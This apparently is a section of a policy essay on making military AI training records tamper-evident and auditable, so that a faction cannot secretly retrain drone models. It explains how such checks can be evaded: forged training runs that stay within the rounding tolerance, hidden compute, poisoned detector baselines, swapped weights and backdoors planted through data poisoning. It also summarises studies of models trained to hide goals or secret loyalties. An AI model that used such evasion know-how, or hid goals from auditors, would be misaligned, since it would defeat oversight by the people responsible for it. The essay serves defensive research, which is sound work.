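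Haber and Stornetta saw the same weakness in their chain. Nobody could insert a document into the existing sequence, but a dishonest time-stamping service could fabricate a whole false sequence, longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. They relied on customers keeping their own certificates, and those customers might be different companies with no common boss. In an armed force, the people holding the copies would probably serve under the commander whose log was in question, and that commander could order them to hand the copies over.

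The operator can also keep two logs, showing the inspector general one that includes a failed test and GAO one that omits it. Each log can pass every consistency proof for years. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can show different versions to different readers, and they conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* argues that such a lie is hard to maintain. The operator has to keep up the false version forever, because the reader who saw it will insist that every later log extend it, and a single mistake or a conversation between two readers would expose the lie. This is reassuring for a public log with thousands of readers, but a classified log might have only three, who work in separate secure rooms and are not supposed to discuss their work by telephone, which makes it harder for them to compare versions.

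Certificate logs have an extra safeguard because the organisation that issues a certificate usually doesn't run the log. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, points out that newer transparency logs drop this separation and rely on stronger protection against inconsistent versions of the log. A military log would probably resemble the newer ones, with the same command training the models and running the log.

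Hashes cannot ensure that an entry is true. Mih (2026) warns in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, an early draft of an internet standard for private logs, that a log whose hashes are all correct can still consist entirely of false records. The operator may also keep a second, undisclosed log.

### Write-once storage and trusted devices

Banerjee and Aarne suggest write-once storage, which can make a log harder to rewrite. Some write-once discs physically cannot be overwritten. Other products sold as write-once use software to prevent overwriting on ordinary hard disks, so an insider with full privileges and physical access may be able to bypass it. Crosby and Wallach objected in their conference slides that "write only" appliances are secure only if they work correctly. They wanted the logger to prove that it was working correctly instead.

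HardLog, a research prototype from 2022, moves the log onto a separate device attached to the computer. The device accepts new entries but does not let the computer delete old ones, even if an attacker has taken over the computer's operating system. This would help against an intruder or the administrator in the drone example, but not against a commander who controls the building and can replace the device with one containing a newly written log.

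Write-once storage is still worth having, because hashes alone cannot restore a deleted entry. But it conflicts with legitimate deletion, which NSA's guidance allows. To permit such deletion, Crosby and Wallach attach labels to the entries and carry them up the hash tree, so an operator can remove an agreed class of old entries and prove that nothing else was removed. Under Mih's simpler rule, the operator may erase a file but must leave its hash in the log.

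### Witnesses

Tampering by rebuilding or duplicating a log fails if an independent party keeps the checkpoints. That party is called a witness, and its job is small and easy to automate.

1. The operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and confirms that the proof starts from the last checkpoint it accepted.
3. It recomputes both roots from the proof.
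4. If both match, it countersigns the new checkpoint and stores it. If either does not, it refuses to sign and raises the alarm.

The check in step 2 matters most. An operator with two logs can produce a valid proof within each, so a body that checks only the proof it is given will approve both. A witness that remembers what it last signed will notice a switch from one log to the other. Mih wants witnesses to treat a failed check as evidence that the log has changed, never as an error to retry. He also rules out witnesses run by the operator, since these are only spare copies.

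A witness never reads the log's entries, and according to Mih a checkpoint reveals only the log's size and how often the operator issues checkpoints. A witness can therefore do its job on a secret log without access to any training data. However, it cannot judge whether the entries are legitimate, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, so someone else has to read them.

Readers should require countersignatures from several witnesses on the same checkpoint. A countersignature shows only that no conflicting version has reached that particular witness, according to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project. If readers accepted a single countersignature, the operator could show one log to the inspector general and another to GAO, each countersigned by a different witness. If there are n witnesses and readers require k of them, two conflicting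 checkpoints need 2k signatures between them, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and a requirement of three, one dishonest witness could be enough. With a requirement of four, three would have to cheat, but the system would stop working if two witnesses were unavailable.

Witnesses also need to know when to expect checkpoints, because an operator who wanted to rewrite an entry could stop sending them. Mih requires the operator to declare a maximum interval, so that a late checkpoint is a warning. The interval also limits how long an entry can be altered without detection. With daily checkpoints, the drone unit's administrator would have at most about a day, plus any delay in reaching the witnesses, to remove the failed test unnoticed.

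Public witness networks are still young. According to transparency.dev, trusted custodians hold 15 ArmoredWitnesses, which are small open-source devices. In 2026 transparency.dev listed witnesses running in a staging environment, while the team was still preparing its production witness.

### Who could witness a military log

No public document shows that any military's training log has an outside witness. The United States has at least four candidates for that role, each with a different weakness.

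The Department of Defense's inspector general would be the easiest witness to arrange. The office already has staff with security clearances inside the department and could run a witness machine in its own locked room. It would also be the easiest for a faction at the top to capture, because the president can remove the inspector general.

GAO answers to Congress, which makes it a better check on the executive branch. Its audits often involve disputes over which documents it may see. A checkpoint contains no documents, so the department would have less reason to object to sharing it, although GAO might still need legislation to require the department to do so.

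A court could hold checkpoints too. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on secret surveillance requests, already stores classified filings, and its judges have life tenure as federal judges. But courts do not normally keep other people's records, so Congress would probably have to assign the task to the court's clerk.

A congressional committee is the least suited to running software every day, but it could put a printed checkpoint in a safe once a week. If the majority party sympathized with the faction, it might ignore a mismatch, so the senior member of each party should have a copy.

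If readers required countersignatures from three of these four witnesses, then by the formula above at least two would have to sign both versions of a duplicated log. A president who installed a compliant inspector general would still need a second witness to cooperate. The arrangement would also keep working if any one witness were lost, but not if two were.

The armed services could also check one another's logs. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) proposed that organisations which distrust one another link their histories together. The Army and the Navy would each record the other's checkpoints in its own log, so neither could rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting the other's log. This would need no outsiders and could run entirely on classified networks. It would work well against a corrupt unit or command, but much less well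 against a defence secretary who could give orders to both services.

### Getting checkpoints out of a classified network

The most sensitive military networks have no connection to the internet, and security officers are wary of anything that leaves them. A checkpoint contains only a number, a date, a 64-character root and a signature, which fit on one sheet of paper. A consistency proof for a log of a million entries adds at most 21 hashes, or about 1,300 characters, short enough to print as a barcode. An officer could print the sheet each evening, and a courier could take it to the witnesses. A data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, could send the same data automatically.

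Security officers might reasonably object that someone could hide a stolen secret in a string of random-looking characters. A reviewer could address much of this concern by recomputing the root on a second machine inside the network. If the two roots match, nobody has replaced the root with a message. The signature is harder to check, so the reviewer might also control the signing device.

The countersignatures then have to return to the classified network so that readers there can verify them. Alternatively, a witness could keep its own machine inside the network and send out only its copies of the checkpoints.

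Publishing the checkpoints would be simpler still. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a daily hash in newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm and tampering with every copy would be very hard. The Federal Register, the American government's daily gazette, could carry one line for each log. Every subscriber, including foreign governments, would then hold a copy, and a faction could not recall them all.

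A published checkpoint reveals the number of entries in the log, so a foreign intelligence service could notice a burst of training before an operation. Mih suggests padding the log with reserved entries but does not specify how. A military could publish a checkpoint at the same hour every day and add enough blank entries for the log to grow by the same amount each time.

### What public certificate logs have caught and missed

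Certificate Transparency is the largest practical test of these ideas. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site controls its address. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says this attack led to public logs of certificates. Anyone can read the logs, so the owner of an address can look for certificates it never requested.

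Honest operators have often broken their own logs. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025 and classes 16 of them as fatal. In six cases a log never included a certificate that its operator had promised to include. In four, a log signed contradictory checkpoints, which is also what an operator keeping two versions of the log would produce. Ayer traces most of the 23 failures to software design, two to cosmic rays and only one to a security compromise. In 2021 a single flipped bit made a log called Yeti 2022 unusable, but *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) says that this would not affect web users.

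A military witness who found two contradictory versions of the log would have to raise the alarm even though the cause was probably a software fault. The sensible response would be to freeze both versions, start a new log and investigate. Writing every entry to two separately run logs would help, because an accident is unlikely to damage both in the same way.

The 1.1.1.1 case concerns the people who read the logs. 1.1.1.1 is the address of a public service, run by the American internet company Cloudflare, that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for it without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. The main browsers would not have accepted them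 by default, but Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina.

Fina issued the first certificate on 18 February 2024 and revoked it 33 minutes later. The first public notice that Cloudflare lists was a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. If Fina logged the first certificate when it issued it, as authorities normally do, the evidence had been public for 561 days by then. Fina had already revoked most of the certificates, some within minutes, but three were still valid. The oldest of these had been usable for more than three months.

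Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice the problem, because it runs certificate logs and sells customers a service that warns them about certificates they did not request. "We failed three times," the company wrote. Its monitoring did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Its filters were not good enough to handle the certificates issued for its own names, which were too numerous for staff to review by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its domains. When outsiders reported the problem privately on 2 and 3 September, staff misjudged both reports.

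Cloudflare reacted only after *Mis-issued Certificates for SAN iPAddress:1.1.1.1 by Fina RDC 2020* (Zhang, 2025) appeared on a public mailing list on 3 September. The logs worked well from then on. Cloudflare replied within 34 minutes. Fifteen minutes after declaring an incident, it had an initial list of nine certificates, and it later used the logs to establish that there were twelve. Fina had revoked them all by the next morning. An inspector general would want a change record to provide the same quick and complete history once a suspicion has arisen.

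Other readers of the mailing list then looked through Fina's other certificates. Within about a day they had found one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and several more with basic errors, such as spaces in the website's name. These certificates had also been publicly visible.

The discovery was also partly luck. Most software that looks up addresses does not require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left its certificates out of the logs, and they might never have been discovered.

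On the web, the owner of an address knows which certificates it asked for, so any other certificate is suspicious. GAO has no comparable list of the training changes that a drone unit should have made. Its staff, or their software, would have to read new entries as they arrived and look for warning signs, such as a failed test followed by a new test set. At 4,500 updates a year, they would have about 18 to check every working day. If most alerts were false, they might leave some alerts switched off, as Cloudflare did.

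## Checking that the record matches what was trained

A log can pass every Merkle proof and still give a false account of the training. Suppose the drone unit's training lead had kept the contractor's 300 examples out of the log and signed an entry that listed only the 12,000 exercise reports. The witnesses would still countersign the checkpoints, because they check only that nobody has rewritten the log.

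A record can be inaccurate because an entry is false, a training run is missing from the log, or the weights on the drones differ from the logged ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of AI treaties in a similar way, with inspectors confirming the computing work that a state declares and searching for work that it does not.

### False entries

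Ordinary data processing is the easiest part to check. A checker who has the raw reports and the filter program from entry 1 can run the filter again. Unless the filter makes random choices, its output will have the logged hash, 3fa9. She can also repeat the tests in entries 5 and 6. She can't check approvals this way, because no calculation shows whether a stated reason was the real one.

Training is much harder to check. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that repeated every run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat only a sample. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic scheme, originally as a way to prove who had trained a model.

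1. During training, the trainer saves the weights at intervals. The trainer also saves the settings, a list of the examples used between one save and the next, and signatures of those examples.
2. The checker picks some of the stretches between saves.
3. She loads the weights from the start of a stretch and repeats its steps on the listed examples.
4. She compares her weights with the ones the trainer saved at the end of the stretch.

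Choi and colleagues added a test for what they call proof-of-training-data that takes less computation. A model briefly does better on examples it has just seen, so the checker can measure its error on a few of the claimed examples before and after the part of training that supposedly used them. If the error does not drop more than it does on unseen text, the model probably never trained on those examples. Checking 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and the researchers saw the same effect in published models with up to a billion weights.

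The test catches a trainer who skips data listed in the record, but not one who adds unlisted data, because the checker can't test examples she doesn't know about. The false drone log would pass, since the model did train on the 12,000 reports. Repeating a stretch of training can expose added data, but only if the checker happens to choose the right stretch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods miss small additions, including ones that plant a backdoor. Their protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, because nobody knows the training data in advance. This gap matters for a military because grading rules are part of reinforcement learning.

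A dishonest trainer can also steer a model by choosing the order of harmless training examples. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed that sets the order from the hashes of the data, so changing one example reshuffles them all and the trainer can't pick a convenient order.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report in *SciCheck* that later researchers constructed false proofs that pass the proof-of-learning check and require fewer resources than honest training.

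### Why an honest repeat gives different weights

Even an honest repeat of a training run rarely reproduces the weights exactly, because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits each calculation among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results depends on details such as the size of its memory caches.

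Engineers can force identical results on one type of chip, but not across types such as NVIDIA's V100 and H100, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The differences build up over many training steps, and two models trained the same way on different chips can have similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions. A checker who retrains the model on a different type of chip therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and a cheat can hide changes small enough to fall within that tolerance.

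SciCheck, published in November 2026, shows how much room this can leave. Nguyen and colleagues designed it for scientists who check one another's models. The trainer posts a plan, trains, and commits each round of saved weights to a ledger as a single hash. The checker then repeats ten randomly chosen 50-step stretches of the training. She also trains her own reference model, which she uses to set the tolerance and judge whether the submitted run's statistics look normal.

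The researchers measured the mismatch as a fraction of the distance the weights moved during the stretch. For their image classifier, the tolerance varied between 0.05 and 0.84, depending on the checker's reference run. In one case, a forger stopped training after 35 of the 50 steps in a sampled stretch. The mismatch was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65, so the forgery passed.

SciCheck rejected every run in which the researchers had corrupted the data labels or tampered with the weight adjustments throughout. It did less well against runs in which the trainer had done only some of the work and invented the rest. If a share s of the stretches is false and the checker repeats k stretches, a forger's chance of escaping is at most about (1 − s)ᵏ. With a tenth of the run invented and ten stretches repeated, that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. In experiments, SciCheck accepted between 31% and 47% of such runs,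 depending on the model. It accepted 2–4% of runs that were 30% invented and none that were half invented. The checker would need to repeat 29 stretches to have a 95% chance of catching a run that is one-tenth invented. SciCheck also wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs.

Repeating the ten stretches took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. The models had at most about 500,000 weights, so neither figure is much of a guide to checking a large language model. The statistical comparison could not distinguish invented runs from honest ones, because a forger can copy the statistics of real training steps.

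A single tampered stretch is the more realistic danger in an armed force. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that SciCheck would select it only 1.5–12% of the time. In the drone example, saving every 100 steps of a 1,000-step run would give ten stretches. If the software shuffled the contractor's examples among the reports, nearly every stretch would contain some. But if someone fed them in one after another, at about 12 examples a step, they would take up 25 steps and could fit inside a single stretch. A checker who repeated three of the ten stretches would then have a 30% chance of choosing that one. She should repeat all ten, because a fine-tuning run is short enough to repeat in full at roughly the cost of the original. The case for sampling is much stronger for initial training.

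### A tighter comparison

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, deal with rounding by comparing gradients, the adjustments that training would make next, instead of weights. They repeated honest training on ten types of NVIDIA and AMD chip, recorded how far the gradients differed, and set the limit at three times that difference. They tested the method on language, image-recognition and image-generation models, the largest being Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights.

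Crude cheating was easy to detect, since changing a single token in the language model's input produced gradient differences several hundred times the limit. Su and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the limit and pushed the model towards 100 chosen wrong answers as hard as the limit allowed. This attacker changed none of the answers, compared with 86 when there was no limit. Comparing weights was a much weaker check over long stretches of training, and all the attacks passed it when the trainer saved the language model's weights only every 2,000 steps.

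In a separate test, the researchers planted ten chosen errors in the language model, and its accuracy on an ordinary benchmark changed by only 0.02 percentage points. The passing score in entry 6 would therefore be weak evidence that entry 4 was true.

For a run of a million steps, the method added 14.3% to the computation when five checkers each repeated a twentieth of the stretches. Saving the weights every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage from about 90 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. The limit rejected at most 1.1% of honest runs, even when Su and colleagues reused it on a different dataset.

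OVIG also ties the repeated stretches to the finished model. Each stretch has to begin with the weights that ended the one before, and the last has to end with the finished model. SciCheck lacks this rule, so a trainer could submit genuine stretches from one run and the finished model from another. For the drone unit, the last saved weights would have to be e913.

These are the strongest results so far for checking fine-tuning, but they cover a narrow case. Most of the language-model runs adjusted only about 25 million of the four billion weights. Su and colleagues warn that a limit set for one model, training method or type of chip may not suit another, and they did not consider attacks on the training program's internal state. Their protocol also relies on the trainer risking a cash deposit, which would do little to deter a faction planning a coup. Nobody has yet shown that repeating the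 training can catch a skilled cheat when all the weights of an eight-billion-weight model are trained, let alone those of a trillion-weight model.

Even a perfect match would show only that the record is accurate, not whether it reveals anyone's intent. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that were later used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the text let users get past the model's safety guardrails. An accurate record of that training would have passed every check described here.

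### Runs that nobody logged

Overseers cannot repeat a training run they do not know about. A faction could fine-tune its own version of the model overnight without recording it in the official log. To find such a run, overseers need evidence of what the chips were doing that does not come from the people who ran them.

One source of evidence is hardware attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses it to sign a measurement of the software loaded when a program starts. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's version covers the chip's identity, firmware and configuration. Relying on it therefore requires trusting NVIDIA's keys.

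The statement identifies the software but not the data that the software reads later, so the training program has to hash the data itself, as Intel's Atlas prototype does. An overseer would also need a statement from every chip for every hour, since a faction would not ask for one during a secret run. A missing statement wouldn't prove a secret run, because a chip that is switched off doesn't produce one either.

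*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that attestation in general shares Atlas's weakness against physical attacks. Commercial services work around this by relying on a cloud company to guard the machines, but a military command that runs its own data centre may also control the guards.

Scale has been another obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that the protection did not yet cover work shared among several graphics chips, and judged it better suited to small tasks on one chip than to large training runs. That is already partly out of date. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between several chips and lets a remote party verify the whole arrangement. A run on 64 chips would usually still span several servers, so a checker would have to collect a statement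 from each server.

Many older chips can't sign such statements. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a workaround in which a trusted processor hands the heavy calculation to an ordinary graphics chip and recomputes random samples of the results. This checks the work the processor handed over, but not any other work the graphics chip did.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting is meant to rule out large undeclared training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes the method. The operator declares every job, a checker confirms the jobs by repeating parts of them, and the two sides compare the total with what the chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, there was no room for a large undeclared run.

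Suppose a military data centre has 1,000 chips. Over 30 days they provide 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 chip-hours. A secret fine-tuning run on 64 chips for 48 hours uses 3,072 of them, or 0.43%. Accounts of chip use accurate to 1% would leave 7,200 chip-hours unexplained, enough for two such runs.

Accuracy of 1% would itself be hard to reach, partly because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that officially needs 10²⁵ operations but takes 1.5 × 10²⁵. If a checker can't tell whether a logged job really needed the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations, an operator can hide other work there. Data centres also have idle time, and somebody has to show that the chips were really idle.

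The operator's software can't falsify the readings of an electricity meter outside the machines, but those readings don't establish how much computation took place. The energy used by each operation varies with the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same reading could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

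Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, a checker using only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machines could do in their declared number format. The figure exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a shorter format that runs faster. Under the strictest conditions they considered, in which the checker also repeats the declared work on chips running at an observed speed and voltage, the figure fell to 0.059. The table converts that figure into chip-hours, but the comparison is rough because the researchers counted operations.

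| Amount of computing | Chip-hours | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 chips for 30 days | 720,000 | 100% |
| Hidden work that power readings can't exclude, strictest conditions | 42,480 | 5.9% |
| Error in accounts accurate to 1% | 7,200 | 1% |
| Secret run on 64 chips for 48 hours | 3,072 | 0.43% |
| Secret run on 8 chips for 6 hours | 48 | 0.007% |

The last row is probably nearer to what the drone unit's small update would need. No plausible improvement in accounting would find it.

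### Recognising training from outside the chip

A checker could try to recognise training by its electrical pattern instead of adding up the work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip. He recorded the chip while it was idle or answering queries, and had software flag anything that looked different from those recordings. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

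The result depends on a clean reference recording. If training ran secretly while the checker was making that recording, the software learned to treat training as normal. When training made up 7% of the recordings used to teach the software, it missed a later fine-tuning run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson recommends that the checker witness the recording and later run known training to test whether the software detects it.

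This is a serious limitation for a military training centre, because its normal work is training. The reference would have to include training, so a secret run would resemble the permitted ones. The probe would be more useful on machines that should only run finished models, such as servers that answer staff officers' questions. Even there, the evidence comes from one chip and one model with 168 million weights.

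Other detectors have covered more hardware, but they also look for training in general. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the built-in sensors on up to eight chips at once, with models of up to 70 billion weights. Their method identified training 98.2% of the time, though less often when the training was disguised, and it assumes that the operator can't tamper with the sensors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole data centre, which detected at least 96% of large, undisguised training runs. Their simulation treats small training and fine-tuning runs as background noise, and the 64-chip run would be among them.

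Most of this research aims to verify treaties on the largest models. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. A faction inside a military would need far less computing power, and it could also rent a few unmonitored machines elsewhere. Baker and colleagues add that the technical layers will probably remain possible to evade until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about the run, which might be only two or three for a small fine-tuning run, and on how loyal those people are.

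### Checking the weights on the drones

A secretly trained model can't command a drone until someone loads it. If a faction loads weights that are not in the log, their hash will match no entry. If it logs the weights as the result of an innocent run, a checker who repeats that run will get different weights. An overseer who can reliably compare hashes and repeat runs does not need to find every secret run, at least where the danger is a change to the military's own drones.

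A drone's software could hash new weights before using them and refuse any whose hash is not in the log, as long as nobody had removed the check. Attestation could help protect the check, because a chip that measured the checking program at start-up would produce a different statement if someone had changed that program. Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas to follow a model through to deployment, but they did not test it on anything like a vehicle that spends weeks out of contact.

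Inspectors could also hash weights in the field. They should read the storage with their own equipment, because a tampered drone could report the expected hash whatever it was running. They could check a random sample instead of every drone. If a tenth of the drones carried different weights, which Davidson thinks might be enough for a coup, a random sample of 29 would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%. If only one in a hundred did, inspectors would need to sample 299 for the same probability.

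The choice has to be random and the visit unannounced, because a crew with a day's warning could put the logged file back. Such visits would still miss a faction that left the correct weights in place for years and replaced them an hour before it acted. Only a check that runs every time the drone loads its weights would catch that, and only if the faction had not already disabled the check.

A matching hash shows that the drone holds the logged file, but not that it is using it, because the drone could store the approved weights and load others from elsewhere. Inspectors could give the drone a set of test inputs and compare its outputs with those of the logged model. Rounding would again cause small differences, and a drone that detected the test could switch to the approved weights until it ended. The hash also does not cover the software that turns the model's output into movement, or any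 learning after loading. Like the standing instructions, each of these needs its own hash or log entry.

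## What an auditor can find in the record

Suppose the drone unit's log is complete and accurate, and the weights on the drones match it. The contractor's file is in storage, signed and dated, with all 300 of its exchanges. An auditor who opens it still has to recognise that something is wrong, and she has thousands of other changes to review.

Researchers have studied this problem by training a hidden behaviour into a model and testing whether auditors can find it. Because the researchers know what the behaviour is, they can score the auditors.

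### Anthropic's auditing game

Several studies build on an Anthropic experiment that Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One group trained a language model to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Teams with differing levels of access then tried to work out what the goal was.

In a Foundation for American Innovation commentary on government AI, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman report that auditors in one experiment found the model's goal only when they had its weights and training data. The team that could only send the model questions and read its answers failed. They add that most outside auditors have no more access than that team. Lamerton and Roger, summarizing the same experiment, write that asking the model directly about its goal never worked under realistic conditions, while tools that examined its internal calculations could recover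 the goal.

The successful auditors had both weights and data, so the human result can't show how much the data contributed. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gives a better idea. Researchers gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools, which try to identify what a model's internal calculations represent. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training examples by their meaning, were both key to success.

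The numbers come from a single game with a single hidden goal, and Anthropic developed its agent on the same game it used for testing. People can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and Anthropic thinks it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful result. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that the players also knew something was wrong with the model and had only to find out what. GAO, auditing a military log, would not know whether there was anything to find.

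### What to keep for the auditor

The game is a good argument for keeping the training data itself. An auditor who had only the hash c41e would be in nearly the same position as the team that failed. If she had the data, she could search it for exchanges in which the model accepts an order without checking who sent it. A search by meaning would find the contractor's examples even if none of them contained the words "loyalty" or "chain of command". The military would therefore need to store the data in a form that auditors can search.

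An auditor would also want working copies of the model from before and after the change, because interpretability tools need the weights. Comparing the two versions shows which behaviors are new.

Audits without the training data do worse than the human success might suggest. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had a second model write a wide variety of prompts. None of the tools read the training data.

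The best tool had success rates above 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up good evidence without helping the investigator, which sometimes ignored the tool, missed the useful evidence among irrelevant output, or failed to form a guess from it. Human auditors with a full change record could easily make the same mistakes.

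Lamerton and Roger's experiments with secretly loyal models also suggest that reading the training data works better than questioning the model. But some harmful training data looks innocent, and *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither frontier models nor human annotators could effectively spot the signals in it.

### How much an auditor can read

A military that makes 4,500 updates a year would accumulate 10,000 in a little over two years. Suppose one of them is malicious and an auditor has time to read 300. Reading those at one a day would take one person more than a year.

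An auditor who reads 300 of 10,000 changes at random has a 3% chance of reading the one bad change. If a program has flagged 500 changes as high-risk, including the bad one, and she reads 300 of those at random, her chance is 60%. Her chance of catching the bad change is the chance that she reads it multiplied by the chance that she recognises it when she does. The table also includes a case in which the program has only a 50% chance of flagging the bad change.

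| How she chooses 300 changes | Chance she reads the bad one | Chance she catches it if she recognises it half the time | Chance she catches it if she recognises it one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| From 500 flagged, with an even chance that the bad one is among them | 30% | 15% | 6% |
| From 500 flagged, with the bad one certainly among them | 60% | 30% | 12% |

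Even a crude flagging rule beats random reading if it has more than a 5% chance of flagging the bad change, because 5% of 60% is 3%. The rule could use fields already in the log to flag a file that arrived the evening before a run, a stated reason that doesn't match the files, a waiver, or a grading rule that exempts a named office. The contractor's file would trigger the first two.

A faction may learn a fixed rule and keep its changes out of the flagged pile, so the auditor should choose some of her reading at random. If she reads 250 of the flagged changes and 50 of the other 9,500, she has a 50% chance of reading any given bad change that is flagged and about a 0.5% chance of reading one that is not. A 0.5% chance is small, but the risk to a faction grows with each change it has to make. If all 300 readings were random, she would read at least one of ten bad changes with probability 1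 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%.

Each change can also contain far more material than anyone could read, though this is not a serious problem for the drone update. Even if the contractor had mixed the 300 exchanges into the 12,000 reports, an auditor who read 300 examples at random would find about seven of the exchanges.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents in the initial training text can plant a hidden trigger. They tested a simple trigger, a phrase that made the model produce gibberish, and 100 documents were not enough to plant it. For the largest model, with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. If the rest of that text came in documents of the same length, an auditor who read 300 at random would have about a 0.05% chance of seeing a planted one.

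Automatic filters do not reliably keep poisoned text out of training data. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text, which is better than they expect in practice. An attacker could still get enough past it by supplying a thousand times as much, and for a model with five trillion weights, that larger amount would be only 0.00029% of the training text. Filters also discard good data, so developers have a reason not to make them too strict.

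### Recognising a bad change

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people predict how training data will affect a model. The study showed 25 machine-learning researchers sets of 150 training examples. Each set looked fairly ordinary but gave a model trained on it an unexpected habit, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For each set, the researchers tried to pick the resulting habit from a list of eight.

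63% of the time, they named a habit that the data had caused. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most sets caused several of the eight habits. When Ye and colleagues counted only the habit each set was meant to produce, the score was 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. That is close to the "one time in five" column in the table. It is probably too low for a file like c41e, whose exchanges openly show a model obeying orders without checking them, but it may be about right for data that never shows the behaviour it causes.

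The typical participant in the study spent 2.6 minutes on each set, while an investigator could spend days. But the task was easier than a real audit in other ways, because participants knew that every set had a side effect and had a short list to choose from. Ye and colleagues excluded four of the 25 participants from the results because they missed a test set whose examples openly displayed the habit. An inspector general's office would also have inattentive readers, but would not identify them as easily.

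### Review by AI

An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 changes, so sampling would no longer limit the auditor. The audit's quality would then depend on how often the reviewer spots a bad change and how many false alarms it raises.

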